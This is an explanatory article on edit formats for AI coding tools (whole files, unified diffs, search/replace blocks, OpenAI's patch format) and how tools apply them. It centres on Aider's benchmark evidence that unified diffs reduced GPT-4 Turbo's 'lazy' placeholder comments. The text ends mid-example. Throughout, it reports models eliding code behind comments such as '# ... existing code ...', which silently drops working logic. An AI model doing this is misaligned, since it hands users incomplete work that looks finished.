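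## What an edit format is, and the main kinds

An edit format is a notation in which a model writes a change, together with a rule the coding tool uses to produce the new file from it. Unified diffs and search/replace blocks are both edit formats, and a model's score on Aider's refactoring benchmark depends partly on which of the two it has to use.

### The formal definition

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old code, C, and the new code, C', and returns a text, the edit. Patch takes the old code and an edit and returns code. For every possible C and C', the two functions must satisfy

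```
Patch(C, Diff(C, C')) = C'
```

Applying the difference between two versions to the older one must produce exactly the newer one. In the shop example, C is the 300-line `cart.py` with the unrounded total, and C' is the same file with the last line of `total()` changed.

When a coding tool edits a file, it runs only Patch. The model writes the edit in place of Diff, which is harder because it has only C and the user's request, not C'. The identity guarantees that a correct edit exists for every change, but the model may still fail to write it. Cheng and colleagues do run Diff, to turn pairs of old and new files into training examples.

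The whole-file format is a special case in which Diff(C, C') = C'. The edit is the new file, and Patch returns it unchanged, without using C.

Under that rule, the 15-line answer with the placeholder comment becomes a 15-line file, which is not C'. A more complex Patch might treat the comment as an instruction to copy the missing code from C, but it would need a way to determine which code the comment stands for. Suppose a second user wants the total rounded and `remove_item()` deleted. A model could abbreviate the result to the same 15 lines. Two different new files would then have the same edit, and since Patch is a function, it can return only one of them, so the identity fails for the other. The comment's position doesn't help either, because it comes after `total()` and some of the missing code, such as the constructor, belongs before `total()`. A person or a second model could guess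 the comment's meaning from the request, but no fixed rule can recover it from the answer and the old file alone.

### The whole file

In the whole-file format, a correct answer to the rounding request contains all 300 lines of `cart.py`, or about 3,000 tokens, and 299 of those lines are copied unchanged.

In Aider's version of the whole-file format, as OpenOxide describes it, the tool takes the file's name from the line above the code and overwrites that file. It doesn't have to find existing text in the file, so an edit can't fail because of a mismatch. The format is also easy for models to produce, and Aider uses it by default for lesser-known ones. But the tool doesn't reject placeholder comments, so Aider's only protection at this point is a prompt that forbids the model to write them.

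### Unified diffs with line numbers

Programmers usually look at changes as unified diffs, which the version-control system Git prints when they type `git diff`. The rounding change looks like this:

```diff
--- a/cart.py
+++ b/cart.py
@@ -128,7 +128,7 @@
         if subtotal < 50:
             subtotal += self.shipping
         tax = subtotal * 0.20
-        return subtotal + tax
+        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
 
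     def save(self, path):
         with open(path, "w") as file:
```

These 11 lines come to about 110 tokens. The first two name the old and new versions of the file. The rest is a hunk, and a larger change would have several. A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a space marks a line that stays, called context. There are normally three lines of context above the change and three below. GNU, the project behind the standard `diff` and `patch` programs, defines each pair of numbers in the hunk's header as a starting line and a number of lines. This hunk covers seven lines starting at line 128 in both the old and new files.

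The `patch` program applies such a diff, and GNU's *patch Find Inexact Matches* sets out how it looks for the right place:

1. It tries the line number in the header, adjusted by however far off the previous hunk was.
2. If the lines there do not match, it scans forward and backward for a place where all the context matches.
3. If it finds none, it scans again without the first and last lines of context, and then without the first two and last two.
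4. If that fails too, it writes the hunk to a separate "reject" file for a person to deal with.

If someone has added ten lines at the top of `cart.py` in the meantime, `patch` will still find the hunk, at line 138. If the same passage occurs twice, `patch` starts looking at the line number given in the hunk, and usually finds the right one. However, GNU warns that a single large offset may mean the hunk went to the wrong place, and guarantees the result only for an exact copy of the file that the diff came from. Git's own command, `git apply`, is stricter. According to Git's manual, by default it never ignores context lines and expects at least one.

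Language models often get the line numbers in a diff wrong, while programs that compare two files always get them right. To write `@@ -128,7 +128,7 @@`, a model has to give the hunk's starting line, but the file it received normally has no line numbers, so it would have to count lines across more than a thousand tokens. It also has to state the hunk's length before writing the hunk. If an earlier hunk added two lines, the second start number in the header must be two higher than the first. `git apply --recount` can at least handle the lengths. According to Git, this option ignores the line counts in the header and works them out from the hunk.

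Cheng and colleagues trained models to write diffs with line numbers, and the edits were much less accurate than whole files, even when every line of the input was numbered. Their patching program placed each hunk by line number alone, without comparing it with the file, so almost every diff applied. However, a standard code checker found heavy damage in the results.

For example, the return statement in `cart.py` is on line 131. If a diff without context gives the number as 130, such a program replaces the tax calculation with the new return statement and leaves the old one below it, where Python never reaches it. The file still loads normally, but it fails when a customer tries to pay, because the new line uses `tax` and nothing calculates it any more. GNU's `patch` would have detected that line 130 didn't match the line to be removed.

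### Unified diffs without line numbers

Aider tells the model to leave the numbers out:

```diff
--- a/cart.py
+++ b/cart.py
@@ ... @@
         if subtotal < 50:
             subtotal += self.shipping
         tax = subtotal * 0.20
-        return subtotal + tax
+        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
 
     def save(self, path):
         with open(path, "w") as file:
```

This is still 11 lines and about 110 tokens, but the tool applies it differently. Aider turns the hunk into two passages, one made of the lines that start with a space or a minus sign and the other of the lines that start with a space or a plus sign. It searches the file for the first passage and replaces it with the second. The first passage is the anchor, and Aider uses only this passage to locate the edit.

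A text anchor can fail by matching nothing or by matching several places. Aider has a separate error for each, according to OpenOxide. The remedy for multiple matches is more context. Zubiaga's *ep cli*, a change to the code of the Zed editor, also lets the editor use line numbers, if the header includes them, to choose between several matches.

Edits often fail to match any text in the file because models copy context imperfectly. Aider reports that GPT models drop comments, docstrings and blank lines, omit the plus sign on new lines, or strip the indentation shared by all lines in a hunk. Sometimes they move on to another part of the file without starting a new hunk.

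Aider handles these mistakes by flexible patching, which means trying progressively looser ways of matching a hunk to the file. If the model rewrites all of `total()` but omits the docstring from both the old and new versions, the old version doesn't match the file. Aider compares the two versions, finds that only the return statement differs, and reduces the hunk to that change. It can then shorten the context until what remains matches. The docstring is ten lines further up, so the edit leaves it in place. If a hunk's indentation has been stripped, Aider compares how far the lines are indented relative to one another. If plus signs are missing, it treats lines in the hunk that the file does not contain as new.

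GNU warns that a faulty result becomes more likely as `patch` ignores more context, and the same risk applies to any loosened match. When even the loosest match fails, the user may see "Failed to apply edit to filename". Aider's *File editing problems* attributes most of these failures to the model not following the format.

Aider's prompt also encourages what Aider calls high-level diffs, which replace a whole function or other large block instead of only the lines that need to change. For `total()`, that would mean 12 lines with minus signs and 12 with plus signs, or 27 lines and about 270 tokens with the headers. The longer anchor is less likely to match an unrelated part of the file, and the model writes the complete old method and then the complete new one instead of switching between old and new lines.

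Cheng and colleagues turned the same idea into two formats, FuncDiff and BlockDiff. For each training example, a program parses the old code into a syntax tree and expands every change to cover a complete unit of code. In FuncDiff the unit is normally a function. In BlockDiff it can also be a loop or a branch, so changing the discount in `cart.py` might require rewriting only the two-line branch that begins with `if item.on_sale`. If the unit's text occurs more than once in the file, the program makes it unique by adding the neighbouring units, then the unit that contains it, and if necessary the whole file. A text search is then enough to apply the edit, without a syntax tree.

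### Search/replace blocks

A search/replace block states the old passage and the new one separately, with no marks on individual lines:

```
cart.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
        return subtotal + tax
=======
        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

This takes 6 lines, or about 60 tokens, not counting the code fence that Aider requires around the block. The markers imitate the ones Git writes into a file when two people's changes conflict. Because Google's Gemini models often put the file name in the wrong place, Aider has a variant for them with the name inside the fence.

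The anchor is the text under SEARCH. One line is enough if it occurs only once in the file. But suppose the class also has an `estimate()` method above `total()`, and both end with `return subtotal + tax`. If the coding tool replaces the first match, it will round the estimate and leave the total unchanged, without reporting an error. Some tools require exactly one match for this reason. According to OpenOxide, the coding tool OpenCode returns an error to the model if the old text is missing or occurs more than once, and asks it to try again with more context.

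To choose an anchor that is long enough, Cheng and colleagues start from the changed lines and add one line above and one below, then another pair, until the passage occurs only once in the file. In the example, the first pair would add the tax calculation and the blank line after the method. If `estimate()` has those too, the second pair adds `def save(self, path):`, which should make the passage unique. A program can do this reliably because it can search the file after each step, but a model that writes its answer in one go has to choose the anchor without that check.

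Search/replace blocks also have a flaw that the formal definition brings out. The identity must hold for *every* C and C', including code that contains the markers themselves. Suppose `cart.py` opens with a docstring that has a heading:

```python
"""
cart.py
=======
Shopping cart for the web shop.
"""
```

If the model quotes this heading to change the description, the tool may mistake the underline for the divider between old and new text. Aider's pattern, which OpenOxide prints, accepts any line of five to nine equals signs, including this one. The problem doesn't arise in most source files. Cheng and colleagues count such collisions as a violation of the identity, so they chose another notation for their own formats, although search/replace blocks were about as accurate.

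### OpenAI's patch format

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* introduces a format called V4A, on which the company trained that family of models. It looks like a unified diff without line numbers, but it can also name the class or function in which the change belongs:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: cart.py
@@     def total(self):
         if subtotal < 50:
             subtotal += self.shipping
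         tax = subtotal * 0.20
-        return subtotal + tax
+        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
 
     def save(self, path):
         with open(path, "w") as file:
*** End Patch
```

That makes 12 lines, or about 120 tokens. The model should give three lines of context on each side and add the name only if those lines don't identify the place, so here it could leave out `def total(self):`.

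OpenAI published a program that applies these patches. It goes through the file from top to bottom. The `@@` line moves the starting point of the search to just below `def total(self):`, past `estimate()`. From there, the program looks for the context and the removed line as consecutive lines. It tries an exact match first, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, then at the beginnings as well. If nothing matches, it raises an error and does not change the file.

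If several places match, the program takes the first one after its current position and gives no warning. It scores how loose each match was but discards the score. If the file has no line identical to the one after `@@`, the program looks for one that differs only in the spaces at its beginning or end. If it finds none, it ignores the `@@` line and searches from its current position. The instructions suggest putting a class and a method on consecutive `@@` lines when code is very repetitive, but this raises an error in the published program.

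The loosest match is risky in Python, where indentation is part of the syntax. If the model strips the indentation from the whole hunk, the program still finds the right place, but it inserts the new return statement at the left margin, outside the method, and the file no longer parses. Aider compares relative indentation to handle this mistake. According to OpenOxide, OpenAI's later command-line tool, Codex, adds a fourth attempt that treats curly quotation marks as straight ones and long dashes as hyphens.

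### Less repetition, but still some exact copying

Moving from whole files to diffs changes two things. The obvious one is that the model no longer has to repeat most of the unchanged code. It still has to copy some of it, however, and the amount depends on the format:

| Format | Lines written | Tokens, about | Lines copied from the old file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 300 | 3,000 | 299 |
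| Unified diff, with or without line numbers | 11 | 110 | 7 |
| Unified diff that replaces the whole method | 27 | 270 | 23 |
| Search/replace block | 6 | 60 | 1 |
| OpenAI's patch format | 12 | 120 | 8 |

These figures are for a single changed line, which is the best case for a diff. If most of the file changed, a diff would have to contain nearly all the old code as well as the new, so the diff would be longer than the whole file.

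If a model changes the spacing inside a line it copies as an anchor, the edit can fail, though the same change can be harmless when the model returns a whole file. OpenAI's current guide to the format, *Apply Patch*, contains an example of this, apparently by accident. The sample file has the line `return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)`, but the sample patch lists the line to remove as `return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)`. The program published with GPT-4.1 ignores spaces only at the ends of a line, so it would reject the patch.

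If the old text quoted in a patch doesn't match the file, the tool rejects the patch, leaves the file unchanged, and can ask the model to try again. When the model rewrites a whole file instead, the tool saves any copying mistakes. Matching the quoted text is the main protection that a text anchor offers against lost code, but it covers only that text. The tool has nothing to compare the new lines with, so it writes them to the file even if they contain a placeholder comment instead of code.

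## Aider's switch to unified diffs: the result and what explains it

In December 2023, a few weeks after the first complaints about GPT-4 Turbo, Aider switched the edit format it used with that model from search/replace blocks to unified diffs without line numbers. According to the notes for Aider version 0.19.0, the new format significantly reduced "lazy" coding. The experiment behind this claim is the most direct evidence that an edit format can reduce placeholder elision, but it was small, and the two setups it compared differed in more than the format.

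### The scores

Aider ran two models on its refactoring benchmark, in which the model has to move 89 long methods out of their classes:

| Model | Score with search/replace blocks | Score with unified diffs | Tasks with placeholder comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 20% | 61% | 12 with search/replace, 4 with diffs |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 59% | not reported |

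The older model's second score understates its improvement because some tasks had files too large for it to attempt, which capped its score at 72%. On the tasks it could attempt, its success rate rose from about 36% to about 82%.

Both formats are diff formats in the broad sense, so the model never had to return a whole file. The experiment compares two ways of writing a partial edit, and it doesn't measure how much elision a coding tool avoids by giving up the whole-file format.

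Aider also tried prompts telling the model to be tireless and diligent, OpenAI's function calls, formats based on line numbers, and other diff-like notations. It reports that unified diffs beat all of these by a wide margin, but gives no scores for the alternatives. Emotional appeals saying that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the score with both formats.

### Four principles

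Aider's developer tried unified diffs as one of the tool's first formats and concluded that any naive use of them is bound to fail. The developer attributes the success of the December version to four principles: the format should be familiar, simple and high-level, and the program that applies it should be flexible.

Unified diffs are familiar because `git diff` prints them by default, so models have seen many of them in training. Simplicity is the reason Aider dropped the line numbers. It is also why Aider avoids JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange structured data. JSON requires a backslash before every quotation mark inside a text and writes each line break as `\n`. A line from `cart.py` such as

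```python
with open(path, "w") as file:
```

turns into `"with open(path, \"w\") as file:\n"`, and one missing backslash can make the entire edit unreadable.

The other two principles, high-level edits and flexible patching, don't depend on the unified diff format. Aider could have asked for whole blocks in its search/replace prompt and applied the same tolerant matching to the text under SEARCH. If these two practices produced most of the improvement, the format itself explains less of it.

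### How flexible patching works

Suppose the user wants the total rounded and also wants `load()`, a method about 20 lines below `total()`, to read files as UTF-8, a standard text encoding. The model puts both changes into a single hunk and skips everything between them, including all of `save()`:

```diff
@@ ... @@
         tax = subtotal * 0.20
-        return subtotal + tax
+        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
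     def load(self, path):
-        with open(path) as file:
+        with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as file:
             data = json.load(file)
```

Aider can still apply this edit:

1. It searches the file for the old passage, which consists of the context lines and the removed lines. The search fails because `def load` does not directly follow the return statement in the file.
2. It normalises the hunk by comparing the old passage with the new one and keeping only the real differences as changes. This has no effect here, because the hunk already marks only the lines that change.
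3. It compares the old passage with the file, looking for new lines that the model forgot to mark with a plus sign. There are none.
4. It tries to match the lines by their indentation relative to each other, which doesn't help either, since the indentation was correct.
5. It splits the hunk into two smaller ones, each with a single run of changed lines. The two overlap, because the line `def load(self, path):` is context for both changes.
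6. The smaller hunk for `load()` now matches. The one for `total()` doesn't, because it still ends with `def load`. Aider varies the amount of context, drops that line, and finds a match.

Aider describes combining these techniques in increasingly permissive ways, so their exact order may differ from one hunk to the next.

Each step also makes Aider more likely to apply the edit in the wrong place. If `estimate()` ends with the same tax calculation and return statement as `total()`, the shortened hunk matches both methods. The line after the return statement could have distinguished them, but the model got that line wrong and Aider had to discard it. Flexible patching also does nothing about placeholder comments in the added lines.

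### What the ablations measured

Aider tested two of its principles by ablation, removing each one to see how much it contributed. Without the instruction to write high-level diffs in the prompt, editing errors rose by 30 to 50%. These errors are diffs that fail to apply, or that apply wrongly and produce invalid code. Switching off flexible patching increased editing errors ninefold, though that test used the 133 short Exercism exercises, not the refactoring tasks.

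Gauthier does not report how common errors were to begin with. As a rough guide, in a later Aider benchmark the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo followed the unified diff format on 97.7% of the Exercism exercises. That leaves about 3 exercises with an error, and nine times as many would be 27. On the refactoring tasks, Gauthier lists the same model at only 47.2%. It made formatting errors on 47 of 89 tasks even with flexible patching, so a ninefold increase there is impossible. Flexible patching may well matter on long files too, but how much is unknown.

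Gauthier's figures for the November preview show that Aider's tolerance of formatting errors and its requests for corrections mattered. The model completed 45 tasks but followed the format on only 35, so at least 10 of its successes came after a formatting error that either Aider or the model corrected.

A failed edit takes extra time and tokens even when the model eventually corrects it, because Aider has to ask for a new version of the diff. Sometimes several retries don't produce one that works. Both ablations measured these failures. Aider doesn't report how many placeholder comments the model wrote under either condition, so the results help explain the higher scores but not the drop in comments.

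### How much of the gain was elision

GPT-4 Turbo passed about 18 of the 89 tasks with search/replace blocks and about 54 with unified diffs, an increase of about 36. After the switch, 8 fewer tasks had placeholder comments.

Those 8 tasks could account for at most 22% of the gain. Even if the 4 tasks that had comments under the new format were different ones, and all 12 of the original tasks lost their comments and went from failing to passing, those 12 would make up only a third of the gain. Failures *without* a placeholder comment fell from at least 59 to at most 35.

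Many of those 59 or more failures probably occurred because Aider could not apply the edits. The April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo followed the search/replace format on only 6.8% of the same tasks. The November model may have had similar trouble following the format, but Aider published no such figure for its December baseline.

Some of the other failures could still involve elision that Aider's comment count missed, including a kind that occurs only in partial edits. To delete a 20-line method with a search/replace block, the model has to quote all 20 lines under SEARCH. If it replaces the middle lines with dots, the quotation no longer matches the file, so the edit fails and no placeholder comment reaches the file. These cases could be identified by reading the failed answers, but Aider did not publish such a breakdown.

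The older model's result also suggests that elision was not the main problem. Complaints about laziness had centred on GPT-4 Turbo, so if unified diffs worked mostly by reducing laziness, June GPT-4 should have gained much less from them. It gained 33 percentage points, against 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. Its maximum possible score was lower, so it achieved a larger share of the improvement open to it (33 of 46 points, compared with 41 of 80). Aider gives no count of elisions for June GPT-4, so it may have elided code as well. But more likely, both models struggled to move long methods with search/replace blocks, for reasons that had little to do with laziness.

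This weakness did not show on shorter code. In Aider's *Code editing benchmarks for OpenAI's "1106" models*, published that November, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 65% on the Exercism exercises with search/replace blocks, slightly more than the older GPT-4 models. Search/replace blocks can also work for long moves. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 62.9% on the refactoring tasks with them, more than GPT-4 Turbo scored with unified diffs.

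### Whether chance could explain it

The increase from 18 to 54 passes is too large to be chance. In the least favourable case, the model would have failed all 18 tasks it originally passed and passed 54 others when using unified diffs. Even then, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments if the format made no difference.

The fall from 12 to 4 is much less certain. The benchmark used the same 89 tasks for both formats, so the comparison depends only on the tasks that had a placeholder comment under one format but not the other. If the format had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to have its comment under either format.

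Aider did not publish results for individual tasks, so we don't know how many of the 4 tasks were among the original 12. If all 4 were, then 8 tasks changed, all in the same direction. Eight coin flips all match 0.8% of the time. If none were, then 16 tasks changed, 12 in one direction and 4 in the other. Sixteen coin flips split at least that unevenly 7.7% of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%, so whether the result passes depends on how much the two groups overlapped.

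Aider's headline claim is that unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo "3X less lazy", but this ratio is imprecise. If we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1 (no reduction) to about 9.

Repeated runs would have narrowed this range, but Aider reports none. *GPT code editing benchmarks*, an earlier Aider article, reports that OpenAI's models could give several different answers to an identical request, even at the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. It says that running every exercise many times and averaging the results would be ideal but too expensive. As a check, Aider's developer ran one version of GPT-3.5 ten times on the Exercism exercises, using the whole-file format, and the scores did not vary much. That is somewhat reassuring, but the refactoring benchmark has fewer tasks and much longer answers,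 and a count of 12 can change by a large proportion when only a few answers differ.

According to the benchmark's instructions, in a copy of its code from Aider (2023), running GPT-4 on all 133 Exercism exercises costs an estimated $10 to $20. The refactoring tasks use larger files and would cost more. The same code listing shows that Aider was still improving its test for the moved functions on 19 December, two days after a change labelled "unified diffs".

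The closest thing to a repeat is Gauthier's later leaderboard, where the November preview scores 50.6% with unified diffs instead of the original 61%. That would reduce the gain from 36 tasks to 27. Aider changed how it handles unified diffs in versions 0.21.0 and 0.21.1, which may explain part of the difference.

Two later releases of GPT-4 Turbo also did better with unified diffs, though by less. In Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the January 2024 model beat the November one with search/replace blocks but did worse with unified diffs. The January model's search/replace score was still below both models' unified diff scores. The April model scored 21.4% with search/replace blocks and 34.1% with unified diffs, a gain of 11 tasks. Unified diffs scored higher for all four GPT-4 models that Aider compared, so they very likely do improve the overall score. Only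 one comparison, 12 against 4, covers placeholder comments.

The advantage was specific to certain models. Aider's documentation says the tool used unified diffs mainly for the GPT-4 Turbo family, to reduce lazy coding. For the much later GPT-5 models, Aider enforces search/replace blocks.

### Less code to copy

One explanation for the effect of edit formats is that models elide code when they have to repeat a lot of it, so a format that requires less repetition gives them fewer opportunities to do so.

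Two findings from outside Aider's experiment give some support to the idea that the amount of copying matters. Sweep, which makes an AI coding assistant, first had GPT-4 rewrite whole files and found that with files of 50 lines or more, the model eventually wrote something like "# Rest of the code". Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o left out more code in longer translations. Neither compared the same edits in whole-file and partial formats.

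The explanation fails for Aider's comparison, however, because unified diffs did not require less copying. Suppose the model has to move the 20-line `shipping_zone()` method out of the class:

- With search/replace blocks, it quotes the 20 lines in one block to delete them and writes them again in a second block to insert them.
- With unified diffs, it writes the 20 lines with minus signs in one hunk and again with plus signs in another.

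In either format, the answer is about 50 lines long, including markers and a little context. Aider's request to replace whole blocks would make many unified diffs longer than the corresponding search/replace blocks, yet the unified diffs contained fewer placeholder comments. This suggests that the amount of copying was not decisive.

The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that models elide less when they have less to copy. Aider designed the refactoring tasks to require a lot of copying in any format. A partial format saves the most copying on everyday edits such as the rounding change, and the benchmark contains no such edits.

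In Aider's earlier tests on Exercism, GPT-4 scored about as well with the whole-file format as with search/replace edits. But those tests used short files, which rarely lead to elision. The tests also showed that a diff format doesn't guarantee shorter answers. When GPT-3.5 managed to follow the format, it often put the entire original file in the first half of the edit and the entire new file in the second, which is twice as much code as the whole-file format requires.

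### Writing for a program

Aider proposes a different explanation. It suggests that unified diffs lead GPT to behave more as if it were writing data for a program than talking to a person. `patch`, the program that usually reads diffs, is fairly rigid, and Aider thinks this association makes the model more rigorous and less likely to leave informal instructions in comments.

This explanation fits the view that placeholder comments are a human convention, and unlike the copying explanation, it can account for a difference between two partial formats. It less clearly predicts an advantage for unified diffs over search/replace blocks, since programs process both. The search/replace markers imitate the conflict markers Git leaves for a programmer to resolve by hand, so a model might associate them with a human reader, but programmers often read unified diffs too. Aider even justifies omitting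 line numbers partly because people usually ignore them when reading a diff.

Function calls offer a better test of whether writing for a program makes a model more thorough. In a function call, the model fills in the arguments of an operation that the tool has defined, normally as JSON, and a program then carries out the operation. People don't normally send each other code in this form, so if this explanation is right, function calls should reduce elision at least as much as unified diffs.

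In Aider's earlier benchmark, every model tested did worse when it returned whole files through function calls than when it returned them as plain text. GPT-3.5 often invented a function called "python" and put a whole file into it. Aider repeated these and similar tests with GPT-4 Turbo in December and again found that function calls gave worse results.

Code in JSON still caused problems for some models the following year. Willison (2024) reprints results from an August 2024 test by Aider, this time averaged over five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 60.5% of the exercises when it wrote code in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chat models normally use, and 54.1% when it wrapped the code in JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 scored 60.6% with Markdown and 51.1% with JSON. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o did about equally well with both.

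These tests, however, count solved exercises rather than placeholder comments. A model might write every line the user needs and still fail because it forgot a backslash. The results with function calls therefore don't disprove Aider's explanation, because they don't test its prediction about elision. They show only that sending the code to a program isn't enough to make an edit succeed.

A more modest version of the explanation avoids the difficulty: the model may reproduce what usually appears in a given kind of text, with no notion of who will read its answer. Git generates a diff from two real versions of a file, so every new line appears in full. A model trained on many such diffs would have been trained on few placeholder comments among the added lines, except where a programmer really added one. Code in a function call would be much rarer in training data, so JSON would not have the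 same effect. This version also fits the failure of the emotional appeals. If it is correct, even a diff meant for a human reviewer should contain little elision, but Aider did not test this.

### Differences in the prompts

Each edit format needs its own instructions, and Aider's differed in ways that could directly affect elision. elifuzz's page *Aider* reprints later versions of the search/replace and unified diff prompts. The search/replace prompt contains instructions to keep blocks concise, break up large ones, and leave out long runs of unchanged lines. The unified diff prompt contains instructions to replace the *entire* function, method or loop. It also includes a statement that the user's "patch tool" needs correct patches, and the warning "Don't leave out any lines or the diff patch won't apply correctly."

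The sample answers in a prompt also matter, because models tend to imitate them. The sample answer in the unified diff prompt rewrites a nine-line function in full to change one call inside it, which demonstrates copying unchanged code without abbreviating it.

elifuzz gives no date for these prompts, and the wording of December 2023 may have been somewhat different. But Aider confirms that its unified diff prompt already asked for whole blocks at the time. A model that has just read a request to be concise, then has to write out a long method twice, has some reason to abbreviate. A request for complete blocks points it the other way.

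Prompt wording alone can change a benchmark score. According to Aider's *Release history*, better prompts in version 0.18.0 raised June GPT-4's score on the Exercism exercises from 64% to 71%, a gain of about 9 of the 133 exercises. The same update greatly reduced GPT-4 Turbo's editing errors. The 7-point gain is much smaller than the 41-point gain in the December experiment, but the Exercism tasks were shorter and left less room for errors. Prompting could account for a larger share of the improvement on long refactorings.

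Unified diffs may also have had more tuning than the baseline. Aider tried many formats and variations before settling on unified diffs, and it used benchmark results to choose between them. The existing search/replace format had no comparable round of tuning for long refactorings before it served as the baseline. If Aider compared the variants on the same 89 tasks, luck on those tasks probably accounted for part of the winner's lead, which could be one more reason for the drop from 61% to 50.6%.

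### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would change one of these things at a time. The same model would do the same 89 refactoring tasks, plus a set of ordinary small edits to long files, once in each of three formats: whole file, search/replace blocks and unified diff. The prompts would differ only in the description of the format and in the sample answer, which would show the same edit in each format.

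For the two partial formats, half the prompts would ask for complete functions and half for the smallest possible edit. Separately, half would say that a program will apply the answer and half that a colleague will review it. The researchers would save every raw answer and apply it twice, once with strict matching and once with flexible patching. Comparing the two matching methods needs no new answers from the model, as long as the researchers don't let it retry.

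The explanations would then predict different results:

| Explanation | Where elision should fall |
|---|---|
| Less code to copy | In partial formats compared with whole files, most of all on small edits, and when the prompt asks for the smallest edit |
| The model writes for a program | In every format, when the prompt says that a program will apply the answer |
| Diffs seen in training rarely contain placeholders | In unified diffs, whoever the prompt names as the reader |
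| Flexible patching | Nowhere, but more edits would apply and scores would rise |

Researchers would have to count elision separately from failed edits, and compare each raw answer with the original code to catch ellipses in quoted passages and silently dropped methods. The people checking a sample by hand should not know which prompt produced each answer.

The experiment would also need more answers than Aider collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12 in 89 to 4 in 89 at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 155 answers in each condition. Two runs of the 89 tasks would give 178, but answers to the same task tend to be alike, so the second run would add less information than 89 new tasks would. Five runs would be safer. The model must also elide code often enough for a reduction to be visible, which rules out models that already write long methods in full.

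## Elision inside hunks and replacement blocks

GPT-4 Turbo still wrote placeholder comments on 4 of Aider's 89 refactoring tasks when using unified diffs. With a diff, the model doesn't have to repeat most of the file, but it can still abbreviate the lines it does write.

The damage a placeholder does depends mainly on where it appears. A placeholder in the search text usually makes the edit fail, which protects the file, but one in the replacement text can delete working code without raising an error.

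### In the text to find and the context

Suppose the user wants to delete `shipping_zone()`, the 20-line method in `cart.py` that works out a delivery zone, and the model shortens the lines to remove:

```diff
@@ ... @@
-    def shipping_zone(self, postcode):
-        # ... rest of the method ...
-        return zone
```

A tool that searches `cart.py` for these three lines in a row won't find them, so the deletion fails and the method survives.

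This protection is weaker if the tool accepts near matches. Suppose the model quotes all of `total()` but replaces one line with a comment, and repeats the comment in the new version. Eleven of the 12 old lines match, so a tool that compares passages by overall similarity might accept the edit and replace the real line with the comment. Aider's code contains such a similarity step, but it never runs, according to the documentation of *editblock* (2026), a Go package with ports of Aider's matching functions.

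Context lines are also part of the text to find. Here the model wants to show which method it is editing, so it skips from the method's first line to the tax calculation:

```diff
@@ ... @@
     def total(self):
         # ... existing code ...
         tax = subtotal * 0.20
-        return subtotal + tax
+        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
 
     def save(self, path):
         with open(path, "w") as file:
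```

Strict matching would reject this hunk. GNU's `patch`, given the same hunk with line numbers, could ignore the two outermost context lines at each end, find the place and keep the file's own lines there. Aider's flexible patching treats lines that the file does not contain as additions the model forgot to mark, so it might do slightly worse and insert the placeholder comment into `total()`. All the code would still be there, but the comment would make no sense.

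### In the replacement text

A placeholder among the new lines is more dangerous:

```diff
@@ ... @@
-        if subtotal < 50:
-            subtotal += self.shipping
-        tax = subtotal * 0.20
-        return subtotal + tax
+        # ... existing shipping code ...
+        tax = subtotal * 0.20
+        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
```

The four old lines match the file exactly, so even the strictest tool applies the edit. `total()` runs and rounds to whole cents, as the user wanted. But the shop no longer charges for shipping on orders under 50. The 15-line answer at least made the shop crash, whereas this mistake could go unnoticed until somebody checks the accounts.

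Unified diffs can contain placeholders like this one. Every line in this hunk is marked, but a plus sign makes the tool add the line whatever it contains, and a comment is as valid an addition as a calculation. This contradicts OpenOxide's statement that unified diffs make such placeholders impossible because every line must be explicitly marked. The 4 tasks in Aider's own results also contradict it, although Aider doesn't report whether those comments were in added lines, so they may not all have led to missing code.

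A model can also elide code when it moves a method. The hunk that deletes `shipping_zone()` from the class must quote all 20 lines to match, but the hunk that inserts the new function can consist of a `def` line, a placeholder comment and `pass`. Both hunks apply, and the body is lost.

A tool that examines each hunk separately has trouble detecting this, because the insertion adds lines and removes none, just like the insertion of a stub for `apply_coupon()`, the method that never existed. Only the deletion elsewhere in the answer shows that the body of `shipping_zone()` was existing code.

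### Whole blocks leave more to abbreviate

The smallest edit that rounds the total contains one old line and one new line, so the model has nothing to abbreviate. If the model replaces the whole method, as Aider's unified diff prompt asks, 11 of the 12 added lines repeat unchanged code, and in a 60-line method 59 would.

Whole blocks help with matching, but they put much more code at risk. The worst case is when a model copies the old method exactly and then abbreviates the new one. If it had abbreviated both, the edit would probably have failed and left the method unchanged.

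Aider reported only editing errors when it tested whole blocks, so it is unknown whether they lead to more elision in practice. Smaller blocks would limit the risk. In the BlockDiff format of Cheng and colleagues, the model would have to repeat only one unchanged line to change the sale discount.

### How Aider handles "..." in a search/replace block

Models abbreviate the text under SEARCH often enough that Aider has a function for it, `try_dotdotdots()`. According to *editblock*, Aider first tries an exact match, then a match that allows for a uniform difference in indentation, then both again without a stray blank line at the start. It calls `try_dotdotdots()` only if all of these fail.

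OpenOxide says the function treats "..." as a wildcard for any content. Aider's source code does something different:

1. It cuts the SEARCH text and the REPLACE text into pieces at every line that consists of three dots and nothing else, apart from indentation.
2. If the two sides have different numbers of these lines, or the dots on one side are indented differently from their counterparts on the other, it gives up.
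3. It pairs the pieces in order, so that each old piece has a new piece to replace it.
4. It searches the whole file for each old piece. The piece must match exactly and occur exactly once.
5. If any piece is missing or occurs more than once, it abandons the whole block and the file stays unchanged.

Here is a block that works:

```
cart.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    def total(self):
        """Return the price of the whole cart."""
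        ...
        return subtotal + tax
=======
    def total(self):
        """Return the price of the whole cart."""
        ...
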